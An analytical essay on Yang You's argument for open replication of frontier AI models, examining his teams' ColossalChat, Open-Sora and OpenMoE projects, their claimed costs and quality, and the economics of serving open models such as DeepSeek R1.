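# Yang You's case for open-source replication of frontier AI models

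## What does Yang You argue, and where has he said it?

Yang You (尤洋) is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and the founder of HPC-AI Tech, a company that makes software for training large AI models. Since 2023 his teams have published cheap, open versions of the methods behind two of OpenAI's closed products, the chatbot ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. The idea behind these projects is that people outside a few rich companies should be able to reproduce the abilities of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), and that good free software makes this affordable.

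Yang You has made parts of this case in talks, interviews and a co-written paper. Much of it also comes from his company's announcements and press releases. The distinction matters because the complaint about closed models comes mostly from the company.

### From faster training to cheaper training

Yang You received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020. His adviser was James Demmel, a former chair of the computer science division there, according to *Yang YOU*, his staff profile at the National University of Singapore (NUS). Yang You joined NUS the same year and, according to his CV, has held a Presidential Young Professorship since January 2021.

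His early research was about training neural networks faster. A network learns from its training data in batches, and after each batch the training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does with an input. Larger batches let more chips work at the same time, but accuracy tends to drop. NUS News' *Teaching a computer to think like a human* (2022) compares this to a child who reads 100 books a day for ten days, instead of ten a day for 100 days, and may not take in the right things. Yang You devised two optimizers, LARS and LAMB, to address this problem. An optimizer is the rule that sets the size of each adjustment, and these two set it separately for each layer of the network. With LAMB, Yang You and his co-authors cut the time to train BERT, an early language model from Google, from three days to 76 minutes.

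明敏, a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives the figures behind that result. The batch grew from 512 examples to 65,536, and the number of adjustments fell from 1,000,000 to 8,599. Multiplying the two gives roughly half a billion examples in both cases, so LAMB kept the total work about the same but let many more machines share it. The 76 minutes is therefore a record for speed, which is of little use to a laboratory with eight chips.

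The issue of cost came up when You founded HPC-AI Tech, known in China as Luchen Technology (潞晨科技), in August 2021. Its investor Sinovation Ventures (创新工场, 2022) places the founding in Beijing. In a profile from that time, 明敏 wrote that small and medium-sized firms often lack the money for hardware on the scale that large models need, but did not attribute this to You in a quotation.

The following January, HPC-AI Tech made the same point at greater length in *Efficient and Easy Training of Large AI Models* (2022), a post signed "Team". It said that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, would cost $12 million and take a single top-end chip more than 100 years. The team wrote that a firm can shorten the wait by renting a supercomputer, but then it also has to hire experts to spread the training across machines, and they cost even more. The post offered Colossal-AI,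 the company's open-source software, as a way to spread the training with few changes to a developer's code. You's quoted remarks in the NUS News profile that April are about scale ("The future of computing is distributed") and don't address openness.

### What counts as open

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025) describes the definition of "open-source AI" as disputed. You's teams use the phrase for more than one thing, and four terms distinguish these uses.

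- **Weights** are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data. The smallest version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, has 7 billion weights. Compressed to four bits each, they fit in about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming card has.
- **An open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example: HPC-AI Tech sells access to it without having trained it.
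- **An open-source model**, in the strict sense, comes with its weights, its training code and its data or a full account of the data. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Sora*, describe such a release, a video model with public weights, code for every stage and a list of the public collections that supplied the training clips. You is the last of the paper's nine authors.
- **Open replication** is the rebuilding of a closed model's method or abilities, with the result published so that others can repeat it. HPC-AI Tech's ColossalChat is one case. OpenAI had released neither the weights nor the training code of ChatGPT, so the team rebuilt the training procedure on top of LLaMA and published its code and data.

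By this standard, the ColossalChat announcement uses "open-source" loosely when it applies the term to LLaMA, because Meta had published no training code and the model's licence ruled out commercial use. A university can adapt a model with the weights alone, but it also needs the code and data to check or repeat the process that produced the model. Repeating that process also requires enough money for the computing.

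### The record from March 2023 to March 2025

The March 2023 announcement of ColossalChat is the fullest early statement of the case. Synced, a technology news site, reprinted it as *ColossalChat*, with a link to the original on a Medium account in You's name. But the text refers to You in the third person, as one of two professors whose expertise went into the software, so it is best read as a company text that You published.

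It begins with the complaint that OpenAI has not opened its models and many people are left guessing how they work. Three questions follow. How can others keep up with the technology and take part in it? How can the high cost of building and applying large models come down? And how can firms keep their core data and intellectual property from leaking through other companies' APIs, the paid interfaces through which customers send requests to those companies' models?

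The team answered the first two with published training code, a data set and software that fits the job onto a single server. The post doesn't explicitly answer the third, though a firm that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't have to send its data to anyone. But such a firm could not use ColossalChat itself, because a disclaimer at the end of the post prohibits any commercial use. One reason was LLaMA's licence. The other was that some of the training data came from OpenAI's API, whose terms forbade customers to use it to build competing models. A company worried about its secrets could follow the published method, but it needed a different base model and different data. HPC-AI Tech recognized this problem, and a later company release on Newswire.ca, *One half-day of training using a few hundred dollars yields similar results*, advertised a version free for commercial use.

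The post is also less hostile to OpenAI than its opening suggests. The team wrote that "a few tech giants" had monopolized earlier technologies, but listed OpenAI among the newcomers that had broken the pattern, along with the open-source projects PyTorch and Hugging Face. The team also thanked OpenAI in the acknowledgments.

In a press release from the same month, *Colossal-AI Releases Open Source Framework for ChatGPT Replication* (2023), HPC-AI Tech estimated that training a model like ChatGPT took at least 64 high-end chips at $14,999 each, or about $1 million, and that its software could save up to half of that. This would make AI more affordable for "organizations of all sizes". The release doesn't quote You, and its line about "a level playing field" comes from Demmel, the company's co-founder and chief strategy officer.

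Yang You's own voice is clearest in the abstract of *Navigating the Landscape of Enormous AI Model Training*, his December 2023 workshop talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He starts from the fact that models have outgrown the hardware, so developers must split them across many chips. He writes that there is no settled way to do this because it takes expertise in high-performance computing, deep learning and distributed systems. He then asks how to cut the cost of training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests), how to fit larger models into limited resources, and how to bring about "broader community access" to large models. The first and last of these questions restate ones from the March post. Unlike in that post, he does not complain about secrecy or mention OpenAI, and the obstacles he describes are hardware and know-how. His CV also lists a tutorial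 at the same conference with a more political title, *Contributing to an Efficient and Democratized Large Model Era*.

The only source for June 2024 is a listener's account. In *MiraclePlus:OpenSora*, chzhyang (2024) praised You's advice on low-cost training and noted some conclusions from the discussion, including that the biggest model makers would probably dominate cloud inference, making it hard for a software company to survive by selling API access alone. chzhyang does not separate You's opinions from those of the other participants.

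The Open-Sora paper followed in December 2024, with all nine authors listed under HPC-AI Tech. Zheng and colleagues write that they aim to foster "innovation, creativity, and inclusivity" among people who make content with AI, and that the project "democratizes" full access to its code and weights. Anyone can download those files, but retraining the model still requires finding the chips.

In early 2025 the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported You's remarks on a partnership with Huawei. HPC-AI Tech had adapted DeepSeek-R1 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with NVIDIA's. You said that he wanted more people to make and deploy their own models, and that he wanted Chinese AI to reach the world. He said that companies like his were valuable because they helped a great many industries put large models to work quickly, and that the joint product would let firms do so at lower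 cost. Neither the national aim nor this kind of project appears earlier in this record. DeepSeek had published its weights itself, so there was nothing to replicate, and the task was to make an open-weight model cheap to run.

Replication was still one of You's topics in March 2025, when he spoke at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference. His CV gives the talk's title as *Open-Sora: Training a Commercial-Level Video Generation Model with $200k*. The title commits him to much more than the phrase "limited resources" did in 2023, because it gives a standard of quality and a price that other people can check.

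Over these two years the emphasis moves from access towards price and deployment. None of the statements takes back an earlier one.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the statements come to this:

1. Closed models shut outsiders out.
2. What stops outsiders from building their own is mainly cost and a shortage of engineering knowledge.
3. Better software lowers both barriers.
4. Publishing code, data and weights spreads the gain.
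5. It is good for more people to take part in building AI.

You argues hardest for the third. Most of his research offers some evidence for it, and HPC-AI Tech has published measurements of its own software, though these vary a great deal. In January 2022 the company reported that Colossal-AI trained GPT-3 up to 10.7% faster than Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for the same job. Fourteen months later it advertised training up to 7.73 times faster for models like ChatGPT, in a press release that didn't name the point of comparison. Both figures may be accurate, but the saving depends heavily on the task and on how good the rival software is, so a small laboratory can't tell from either figure how much it would save.

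The second premise is only partly supported. The $12 million for GPT-3 and the million dollars' worth of chips for a ChatGPT-like model show that cost is a barrier, and the NeurIPS abstract explains why expertise is another, but the word "mainly" is unsupported. ColossalChat also faced barriers that better software could not have removed, namely Meta's licence and OpenAI's terms of use. The project started from weights that Meta had paid to train and chose to release. Without them, the team would first have had to train a base model, which is a much larger job.

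The first premise is mostly asserted, partly because "shut out" could mean several things. In March 2023, people in many countries could use ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China, where HPC-AI Tech began. The ColossalChat post does not mention this. Even ChatGPT's users did not know how OpenAI had built it, could not change it, and did not control the data they typed into it. The ColossalChat team named the lack of control over data as a danger to firms. This is the only concrete harm in the post, and the team gave no example of a leak.

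You has done more to act on the fourth premise than to defend it. According to his CV, Colossal-AI has 41,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and more than 100 large corporate users, including IBM, Oracle and Walmart. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest. The number of corporate users measures use, but these companies are hardly the outsiders of the first premise.

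He only asserts the fifth. The terms "democratized", "inclusivity" and "broader community access" all presuppose that wider participation is good, and none of these texts gives a reason.

The second and third premises are the best supported, but they would justify cheaper training software even if HPC-AI Tech kept the code secret and sold it. You's case for openness depends on the other three, which have less support. In the NeurIPS abstract, the statement most plainly his own, he describes only the tool, Colossal-AI, as open-source. The call to open the models themselves comes from the company's announcement and the co-written paper.

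## What did his teams reproduce, and at what cost?

OpenAI had outlined how it built ChatGPT and Sora, and You's teams used those outlines to copy the sequence of training steps. Only a comparison of the finished models can show whether the copies are as capable as the originals. HPC-AI Tech's announcements often present copying the method and matching the originals' capability as one achievement.

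### ColossalChat

A language model straight out of pretraining, its long first training on general text, merely continues whatever text it receives. OpenAI turned such a model into a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The ColossalChat team followed the same three stages, starting from the versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion weights:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on example questions with good answers, and learns to answer in the same way.
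2. **Reward model.** People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate model learns from the rankings to score any answer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest part to run because it needs four models at once: the chatbot, the reward model, a "critic" that predicts the score an answer will get, and a copy of the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning, used as a reference point. The team also mixed in some training on ordinary example answers so that the chatbot would keep its earlier language skills.

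The team collected real questions from social media and used OpenAI's API to generate more in the same style. This produced 104,000 examples in English and Chinese, and annotation cost about $900, according to the announcement that Synced reprinted. The $900 covered only the data, and the team gave no figure for computing.

Colossal-AI offers several ways to fit such work onto modest hardware, including offloading. During training, a graphics chip (GPU) normally holds the model's weights and the optimizer's running records for each weight. Colossal-AI can move these records to the computer's ordinary memory or disk, which frees space on the GPU but adds time for copying.

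Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full correction has about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA writes the correction as the product of two thin tables, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. It assumes the correction is simple enough to take this form.

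4-bit quantization fits the 7-billion-weight model into about 4 GB by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks the weights from 14 GB to 3.5 GB. The 4 GB is enough only for the finished model to generate short answers. Training it takes far more memory.

### The 1.6 GB, the 7.73 and the million dollars

Shortly before ColossalChat, HPC-AI Tech released a more general framework for ChatGPT-style training. The company claimed that the framework made training up to 7.73 times faster and that the process needed only 1.6 GB of GPU memory. Synced's *Open Source Solution Replicates ChatGPT Training Process!* (2023) gives the details behind both figures.

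The 1.62 GB is the minimum for a model with 120 million weights. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many. The 7.73 figure compares training on one server with plain PyTorch, the standard open-source library. The company did not state the size of the model in that test. But it wrote that plain PyTorch could start training on such a server only with small models, such as one with 774 million weights, so the tested model can't have been much larger. In the same text, the company wrote that Colossal-AI raised the limit on the size of model that could start training on a single high-end chip from 780 million weights to 8 billion, which would probably matter more to a small laboratory.

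HPC-AI Tech put the hardware for a model of GPT-3's size at about $1 million and promised to save up to half of that. The exact purchase price of 64 chips is $959,936, and using 32 instead would save $479,968. The price covers only the chips needed to start the job, not servers, networking or electricity, and it doesn't depend on how long training takes. It also assumes that the buyer already has a pretrained model.

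The saving did not come from a finished chatbot either. HPC-AI Tech's post, *Replicate ChatGPT Training Quickly and Affordable with Open Source Colossal-AI*, gives the command for the 175-billion-weight version, which starts a benchmark on four servers with eight chips each. According to the launch text, the check on convergence (whether training settles on a good model) was still in progress.

### Did ColossalChat match ChatGPT?

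In its announcement, the team claimed "comparable results to ChatGPT and GPT-3.5" with fewer than 10 billion weights. The evidence was a handful of samples, including an answer to a quiz question, an email and an algorithm. The team reported no benchmark scores or blind comparison, and a few samples chosen by the developers can't show that the model matched ChatGPT or GPT-3.5.

The developers were much more modest in the project's README, the description that accompanies the code. In a copy on GitHub, they call the 7-billion-weight version "just a baby model" and warn that it may give incorrect information, can't hold a conversation over several turns, reasons and calculates poorly, and can't count the items in a list. They say its multilingual results are poor because Meta trained LLaMA mainly on English. That weakness is hard to reconcile with the announcement's claim of bilingual proficiency.

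According to the README, the gap was also hard to close because fine-tuning can do little to make up for knowledge that the base model did not gain in pretraining. RLHF mostly changes how a model uses what it already has. ColossalChat got its knowledge from Meta's weights and many of its examples from OpenAI's models, so it was hardly an independent rebuild of ChatGPT.

ColossalChat reproduced the method. Stanford's Alpaca, an earlier chatbot built on LLaMA, had stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and ColossalChat added working code for the other two stages. The code is useful even if the parity claim is wrong, because a team with a better base model could use it too.

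### How Open-Sora makes a video

OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024. In early March, HPC-AI Tech published a first scheme for replicating it, with a headline saving of 46% based on a speed test on one eight-chip server. The team acknowledged that Sora's structure was unknown, so it supported three common designs.

Sora is a diffusion transformer, a network that makes a video by gradually removing noise. The process begins with an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses a video into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into frames. During training, the program mixes the grid with random noise. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Sora 2.0*, write the mixture as

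$$X_t = (1-t)X_0 + tX_1$$

where $X_0$ is the compressed video, $X_1$ is pure noise and $t$, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. The transformer receives the mixture and a caption, and learns to predict $X_0 - X_1$, the direction that leads from the noise to the video. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps in the predicted direction, and the autoencoder turns the result into frames. Open-Sora 1.2 needs 30 steps.

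Attention, in which the transformer compares patches of the video with one another, takes the most computation. If 16 frames have 256 patches each, comparing every patch with every other takes about 16.8 million comparisons. The first Open-Sora models instead compared each patch with the others in its own frame, then with those at the same position in other frames, which takes about 1.1 million. The measured gain was smaller, up to five times according to HPC-AI Tech, because attention is only part of the computation.

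### From $10,000 to 35,000 chip-hours

HPC-AI Tech announced Open-Sora 1.0 two weeks after the first scheme and said reproduction cost about $10,000. It listed $7,000 for training on a large set of videos and $4,500 for fine-tuning on better ones, which add up to $11,500. The team skipped an earlier stage of the plan, large-scale training on images, by downloading an existing image model, PixArt-α. A later HPC-AI Tech slide reads, "We just use PixArt-α by Huawei". The $10,000 therefore covered only teaching an image model to produce motion. The team trained on only 400,000 clips and acknowledged flaws in the output, including a turtle with an extra foot.

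Version 1.2, from June 2024, was a much larger effort. Zheng and colleagues used 30 million clips, about 80,000 hours of video, and trained in three stages:

- 40,000 hours of mostly low-resolution, watermarked stock footage, at 240p and 360p
- 41,000 hours from a larger public collection, mainly at 360p and 480p, in a stage the team did not finish
- 5,000 hours of selected high-quality clips, at 720p and 1080p

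The model could make videos up to 16 seconds long at up to 720p. On VBench, an automated benchmark for short videos, it scored 79.76%, the highest of the open models in the paper's comparison. These included Open-Sora Plan, a separate project from Peking University, whose best version scored 78.00%.

Zheng and colleagues report that training took 68,000 steps and about 35,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, which would cost $70,000 at $2 per chip-hour. But the 68,000 steps cover only the three video stages. Before those, the team adapted another PixArt model to video over about 155,000 steps on eight chips, and trained part of its autoencoder for 1.2 million steps. The 35,000 chip-hours seem to exclude this earlier work, since the paper describes the main training as two weeks on 96 chips, which already comes to about 32,000.

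### Open-Sora 2.0 and its $200,000

Open-Sora 2.0 has 11 billion weights, ten times as many as version 1.2. Peng and colleagues give its training cost as follows, assuming each NVIDIA H200 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Clips | Chips | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, 256 pixels | 70 million | 224 | 10 | $107,500 |
| Text and image to video, 256 pixels | 10 million | 192 | 2 | $18,400 |
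| Text and image to video, 768 pixels | 5 million | 192 | 8 | $73,700 |

Training took 4,160 chip-days in total and cost $199,680. Much of the saving came from the order of the training stages. Training on a five-second video is 40 times slower at 768 pixels than at 256, so the team taught the model motion at low resolution first, then sharpness in a short final stage. The team also started from the weights of Flux, an image model from Black Forest Labs, and used the autoencoder of HunyuanVideo, an open model from Tencent.

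The evidence on quality is much better than it was for ColossalChat. Ten professional evaluators compared videos made from 100 prompts without knowing which model had made each one. Each model got one attempt per prompt, so the team couldn't pick its best results. Peng and colleagues report that Open-Sora 2.0 beat its rivals, including the closed Runway Gen-3 Alpha and Luma Ray2, on at least two of three criteria: visual quality, fidelity to the prompt and motion. On VBench, the gap between Open-Sora and OpenAI's Sora shrank from 4.52% with the earlier version to 0.69% with 2.0.

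However, the team chose the prompts and ran the test itself, and the comparison also depended on Flux, a model it had not trained. By default, Flux generates the first frame from the prompt and Open-Sora animates it. The look of the video and its match to the prompt are therefore partly due to Flux, and Peng and colleagues themselves link the VBench result to this arrangement.

Despite its close VBench score, Open-Sora 2.0 also didn't reproduce everything Sora could do. It makes videos of up to five seconds at up to 768 by 768 pixels, while Sora could make 20 seconds at 1080p, according to The Decoder's *Open-Sora 2.0 matches competitive AI video models at 90% lower training costs* (2025). Even Open-Sora 1.2 made longer videos. "Commercial-level" is a fair description of 2.0's short clips by the standards of early 2025.

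### What the price leaves out

Peng and colleagues describe the $200,000 as the cost of "a single full training run", a limit the title doesn't mention. The sum excludes failed runs and smaller experiments. It also excludes filtering and captioning the clips, some of which the team did with Qwen 2.5 Max, a closed model from Alibaba. The team also trained two versions of its own autoencoder and a faster video model on 160 chips, but the table doesn't include that training.

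The training bill also leaves out salaries. The report credits 32 contributors besides You, 19 of whom worked on the project from start to finish. The bill comes to about $6,200 for each of the 32, so a few months' pay for the team would probably have exceeded it.

The team also started from the weights of Flux, an image model, to avoid the high cost of training one. Black Forest Labs had already paid that cost.

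For a laboratory that wants to repeat the run, $200,000 is a reasonable estimate of the computing bill, because it can download Flux for free and doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments. Developing a new model of this quality would require a much larger budget. The comparison with other developers is rough. The Decoder reproduces the team's estimates of $2.5 million for Meta's Movie Gen and $1 million for Step-Video-T2V, which has nearly three times as many weights as Open-Sora 2.0.

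Repeating the run also requires the data. Zheng and colleagues named the public collections behind version 1.2, but Peng and colleagues describe how they filtered their 70 million clips without naming the source. The project's README, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, calls version 2.0 "fully open-source" but lists only checkpoints (saved weights) and training code, which is a looser use of the term than the strict one. Without the same data, an outsider can repeat the training method but can't check the original result exactly.

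### OpenMoE, a model without borrowed weights

You's university laboratory also trained a language model from scratch. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), with You as the last author, describes a family of mixture-of-experts models that the team released with code and public training data. Some layers in these models contain 32 small networks, or "experts", and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to two of them. The main model has about 8 billion weights but uses only about 2 billion per token, so training it takes less computation than training an ordinary model of the same size.

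The team trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens, using between 64 and 512 of Google's TPU chips, depending on how many were available. It did slightly better than OpenLLaMA-3B, another small open model, on a trivia test (32.7% against 29.7%) and slightly worse on average across 13 other tasks (46.1% against 48.7%). It scored 26.2% on MMLU, a harder multiple-choice exam on which guessing would give 25%.

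Xue and colleagues openly report several problems. More than half of the early training data was computer code, which they later thought was too much. The router's assignments of tokens to experts became fixed very early in training, largely regardless of context. When an expert was full, the model dropped later tokens, which probably hurt its performance in longer conversations. The team stopped training a 34-billion-weight version after 200 billion tokens because they lacked the computing power. The chat version still depended on OpenAI, since they fine-tuned it on answers from GPT-4.

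OpenMoE is the most complete release of the three projects, but its model was the weakest relative to the frontier at the time. ColossalChat and Open-Sora 2.0 looked far more capable for their price, largely because other companies had paid for the pretraining. Xue and colleagues concede that later, partly open models such as Mixtral were "significantly better", but add that outsiders can't tell how those models were made because their developers kept the data private.

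A fully open model can still be strong, though. Later in 2024, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues released the weights, data, code and training logs of a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 1 billion weights per token. They report in *OLMoE* that it outperformed Llama2-13B-Chat, a much larger model from Meta.

### Open video models in 2026

The models Open-Sora 2.0 was meant to match soon fell behind. *Multimodal Arena*, OpenEnvision Lab's February 2026 ranking by human votes, placed OpenAI's original Sora 30th and Luma Ray2 31st for text-to-video. Several open-weight models ranked above both, including Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Alibaba's Wan 2.2.

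Newer closed models were still well ahead that June. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, the two leaders each had 1,211 points, and the best open-weight model, LTX-2.3 Fast from Lightricks, had 976. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of 235 points means voters would prefer either leader about four times in five.

By August the gap had almost closed in a related task, turning a still image into a video with sound. MiniMax H3, an open-weight model released in July, had 1,184 points on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, against 1,191 for the leader, ByteDance's closed Seedance 2.0, a difference within the margin of error. In November, MiniMax H3 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a ranking of open models that make video with sound from text. Open-Sora is not on that list, but its absence is weak evidence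 about its quality because it makes silent video.

MiniMax, Tencent, Alibaba and Lightricks developed these models themselves and then published the weights. The best open video models of 2026 therefore came more from companies releasing their own work than from teams replicating someone else's.

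## Do open models bring the frontier within reach of universities and small firms?

How much a university or small firm gains from an open model depends on what it wants to do with it. An open release affects four costs differently:

- **Training from scratch** means paying for the computing, data and staff behind a new model. A release spares users this cost as long as the published model suits them. Anyone who needs a different one still has to pay.
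- **Fine-tuning** adapts a model that someone else trained. A release opens this to outsiders, who pay only for the further training.
- **Running a model for oneself** takes chips, electricity and someone to look after them. A release removes the developer's fee and control, but the user still has to pay for all three.
- **Serving a model to many customers** takes the same things on a larger scale, plus spare capacity for busy hours. A free licence helps, but every competitor gets it too.

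Few universities could match the funding of companies that train leading models from scratch, and the cost of that training is easy to understate. DeepSeek said that training a leading model cost $5.58 million. According to unwire.hk, a Hong Kong technology site, Yang You objected that this paid for a single experiment and that full development might take dozens. His own team's $200,000 figure for Open-Sora 2.0 also covers only one experiment. Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, quote a similar complaint from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. In May 2026, Huanqiu reported that the developer of the Kimi models had just raised $2 billion and that its rival StepFun was about to raise nearly $2.5 billion.

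Fine-tuning is far cheaper. On Colossal-AI's project page, HPC-AI Tech says it further trained the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 on 8.5 billion tokens, about 0.4% of what Meta had used. The training took half a day and cost a few hundred dollars. The model's score on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, rose from 33.0% to 49.9%. A 13-billion-weight version cost $5,000. These are the company's own figures, and Llama 2 had a lot of room to improve in Chinese, but almost any laboratory could afford this.

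### What HPC-AI Tech sells

HPC-AI Tech gives Colossal-AI away and sells cloud computing to its users. According to his CV, Yang You is the company's chairman, and it has raised $70 million since 2021. Of that, $50 million came in September 2024, for a video model and a GPU platform. The Colossal-AI page advertises the company's cloud service above the installation instructions and offers 300 bonus credits to academics who deposit $1,000.

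Yang You compared this cloud service to Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing app, in the 鉅亨網 report on his partnership with Huawei. He wanted an automated platform that let customers train or run a model two to five times faster for the same money. The partnership also covered API access to R1 and ready-made machines for running it.

A company like this needs open models, because its customers can't fine-tune or host a model without access to its weights, so its enthusiasm for openness calls for some caution. The same business also gives Yang You practical knowledge of what the machines cost. His criticism of selling API access is harder to attribute to self-interest, since his own company was selling it at the time. However, a gloomy view of that business does suit a firm that also rents out chips.

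### The DeepSeek service of February 2025

HPC-AI Tech launched its R1 service on Huawei's Ascend chips in early February 2025, offering free trials and saying the chips performed as well as high-end GPUs. Chinese firms use the term "model-as-a-service" for this kind of business, in which a provider runs a model and charges customers by the token. Yet that same month You wrote that it might be the least profitable business model in China in the short term, according to TMTPost's *Tech Giants Incur Hefty Loss by Integrating DeepSeek*.

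unwire.hk gives his calculation. Providers charged 16 yuan per million output tokens for the full R1. One that sold 100 billion tokens a day would therefore take in 48 million yuan a month. You estimated that it would need about 4,000 machines with NVIDIA H800 chips, at a monthly cost of 450 million yuan, and so would lose about 400 million. More users would only mean bigger losses.

On March 1, HPC-AI Tech announced that it would stop the service in a week and refund unused balances. It gave no reason, but TechNode reported that insiders had told the news site Sina Tech the service cost too much to run.

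DeepSeek published its own figures the same day. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek's models had processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens over 24 hours. For 56.3% of the input tokens, DeepSeek could reuse stored results from earlier requests, and it charged less for those tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the prices used to calculate income: $0.14 per million tokens for reused input, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. If every token had sold at those prices, the day's income would have been $562,027. DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The difference is 545% of the cost. Most companies would state the profit margin as a share of income, which is about 85%.

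DeepSeek called the margin theoretical. Its website and app were free, its other main model, V3, sold for less than R1, and it gave discounts at night. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes the company as saying its actual income was "substantially lower".

Yang You objected that the figure was based on machines fully occupied by users of DeepSeek's own app and website, whereas a reliable API service needs about five times as much computing power in reserve. DeepSeek's supporters attacked him online, and he deleted his posts and publicly apologized.

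Others in the industry had already responded to his February post, and most of the people TMTPost interviewed expected model-as-a-service to survive. One, under a pseudonym, said that the money came mainly from projects for large companies, and compared the model to a raw ingredient and the finished service to a restaurant meal. This interviewee conceded much of You's point, which was about selling the model itself.

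### Throughput and idle chips

The gap between the two calculations comes down to three numbers: the hourly rent of a chip ($P$), the number of tokens it generates per second when busy ($T$), and the share of the time it is busy ($u$). The cost of a million output tokens is

$$C = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times P}{3{,}600 \times T \times u}$$

A chip that costs $2 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second produces 3.6 million tokens in a busy hour, at $0.56 per million. If it is busy only a fifth of the time, a million tokens cost $2.78, more than R1's price of $2.19.

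| Tokens per second | Always busy | Busy 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.56 | $2.78 |
| 250 | $2.22 | $11.11 |

DeepSeek's own throughput was close to the first row. At $2 an hour, $87,072 rents 1,814 chips for a day, so each chip generated about 1,070 output tokens per second on average. You's 4,000 machines, assuming eight chips in each, would have generated only about 36 per chip. His estimate implies a rent of about $2.70 per chip-hour, not far from the $2 used for DeepSeek. He made it before DeepSeek published its figures, but he underestimated what the hardware could do by a factor of about 30.

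At DeepSeek's throughput, 100 billion tokens a day would take about 135 machines. At You's prices, these would cost 15 million yuan a month, and the service would earn 48 million. With five times as many machines, to allow for his reserve, the cost would rise to 76 million and the service would lose money. Income from input tokens, which he left out, would bring it close to breaking even. His objection to the 545% figure is therefore much better supported than his original estimate.

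SiliconFlow, the company Yuan Jinhui founded, also began selling R1 on Chinese chips in February 2025, but it stayed in the market. According to its *Application Proof*, filed in 2026 for a listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, SiliconFlow worked with Huawei's cloud division to get more than 1,920 output tokens per second from each chip on R1. That is over 50 times the rate in You's estimate. Good engineering could clearly make the model much cheaper to serve.

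But SiliconFlow still lost money on what it sold. In 2025, its cost of revenue was 124% of its revenue, which it blamed mainly on leased chips that were still underused. Its public cloud business did worse, with a gross margin of minus 119%, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Toll Booth*, meaning it spent more than two yuan for each yuan of revenue. PPLabs, another Chinese provider, had a gross margin of minus 10.7% in its AI cloud business, according to Lee's *PPLabs eyes capital refresh as losses linger on heavy investments*. These losses support You's more limited claim about the short term, but they don't prove that the business can never be profitable, since young companies often sell below cost to win customers.

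### Why free weights can favour large operators

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. It can use one reading for a whole batch of customers' requests, so a full batch makes each token much cheaper. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek spreads its experts over many chips. Chen (2025), in *DeepSeek再爆猛料!推理系统成本利润率惊人,影响多大?*, explains that this allows larger batches and reduces the amount each chip has to read. But keeping all those experts in use takes a great many simultaneous requests, which a small provider doesn't have.

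Large operators can also use idle chips for other work. DeepSeek moves some of its machines to research and training at night, so its $87,072 cost figure covers only the chips that were serving customers. A small provider on a fixed lease also pays for its chips when demand is low.

The most efficient hardware also comes in large units. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* compares NVIDIA's B300 chips with the GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked chips. When each user receives 88 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.13 on the B300 and $0.07 in the cabinet. At 162 tokens per second, they cost $1.18 and $0.38, although the B300 is cheaper at the highest speeds. At SemiAnalysis' price of $2.65 per chip-hour, the cabinet costs about $191 an hour, even when idle.

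A small provider can't make up for these disadvantages with a better model, because everyone has the same weights. Some rivals don't charge. In February 2025, Tencent was testing free access to the full R1 inside WeChat, its messaging app. Better software may not help for long either. According to *MiraclePlus*, one conclusion of the discussion at You's June 2024 talk was that faster inference software would bring little further gain once language models settled on a common structure. By 2025, SiliconFlow ranked fourth among China's token suppliers with only 1.5% of the volume.

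The price war hurts small firms that want to sell access to open models, but it keeps bills down for those that only want to use them.

### What universities and small firms can afford in 2026

SiliconFlow's average revenue per customer in 2025 shows how much the cost depends on the kind of access.

| Service | Customers | Average revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models, paid for by the token | 716,012 | 20 yuan (about $3) |
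| Reserved chips in the cloud | 49 | 305,353 yuan (about $45,000) |
| Software on the customer's own machines | 20 | 1,303,448 yuan (about $191,000) |

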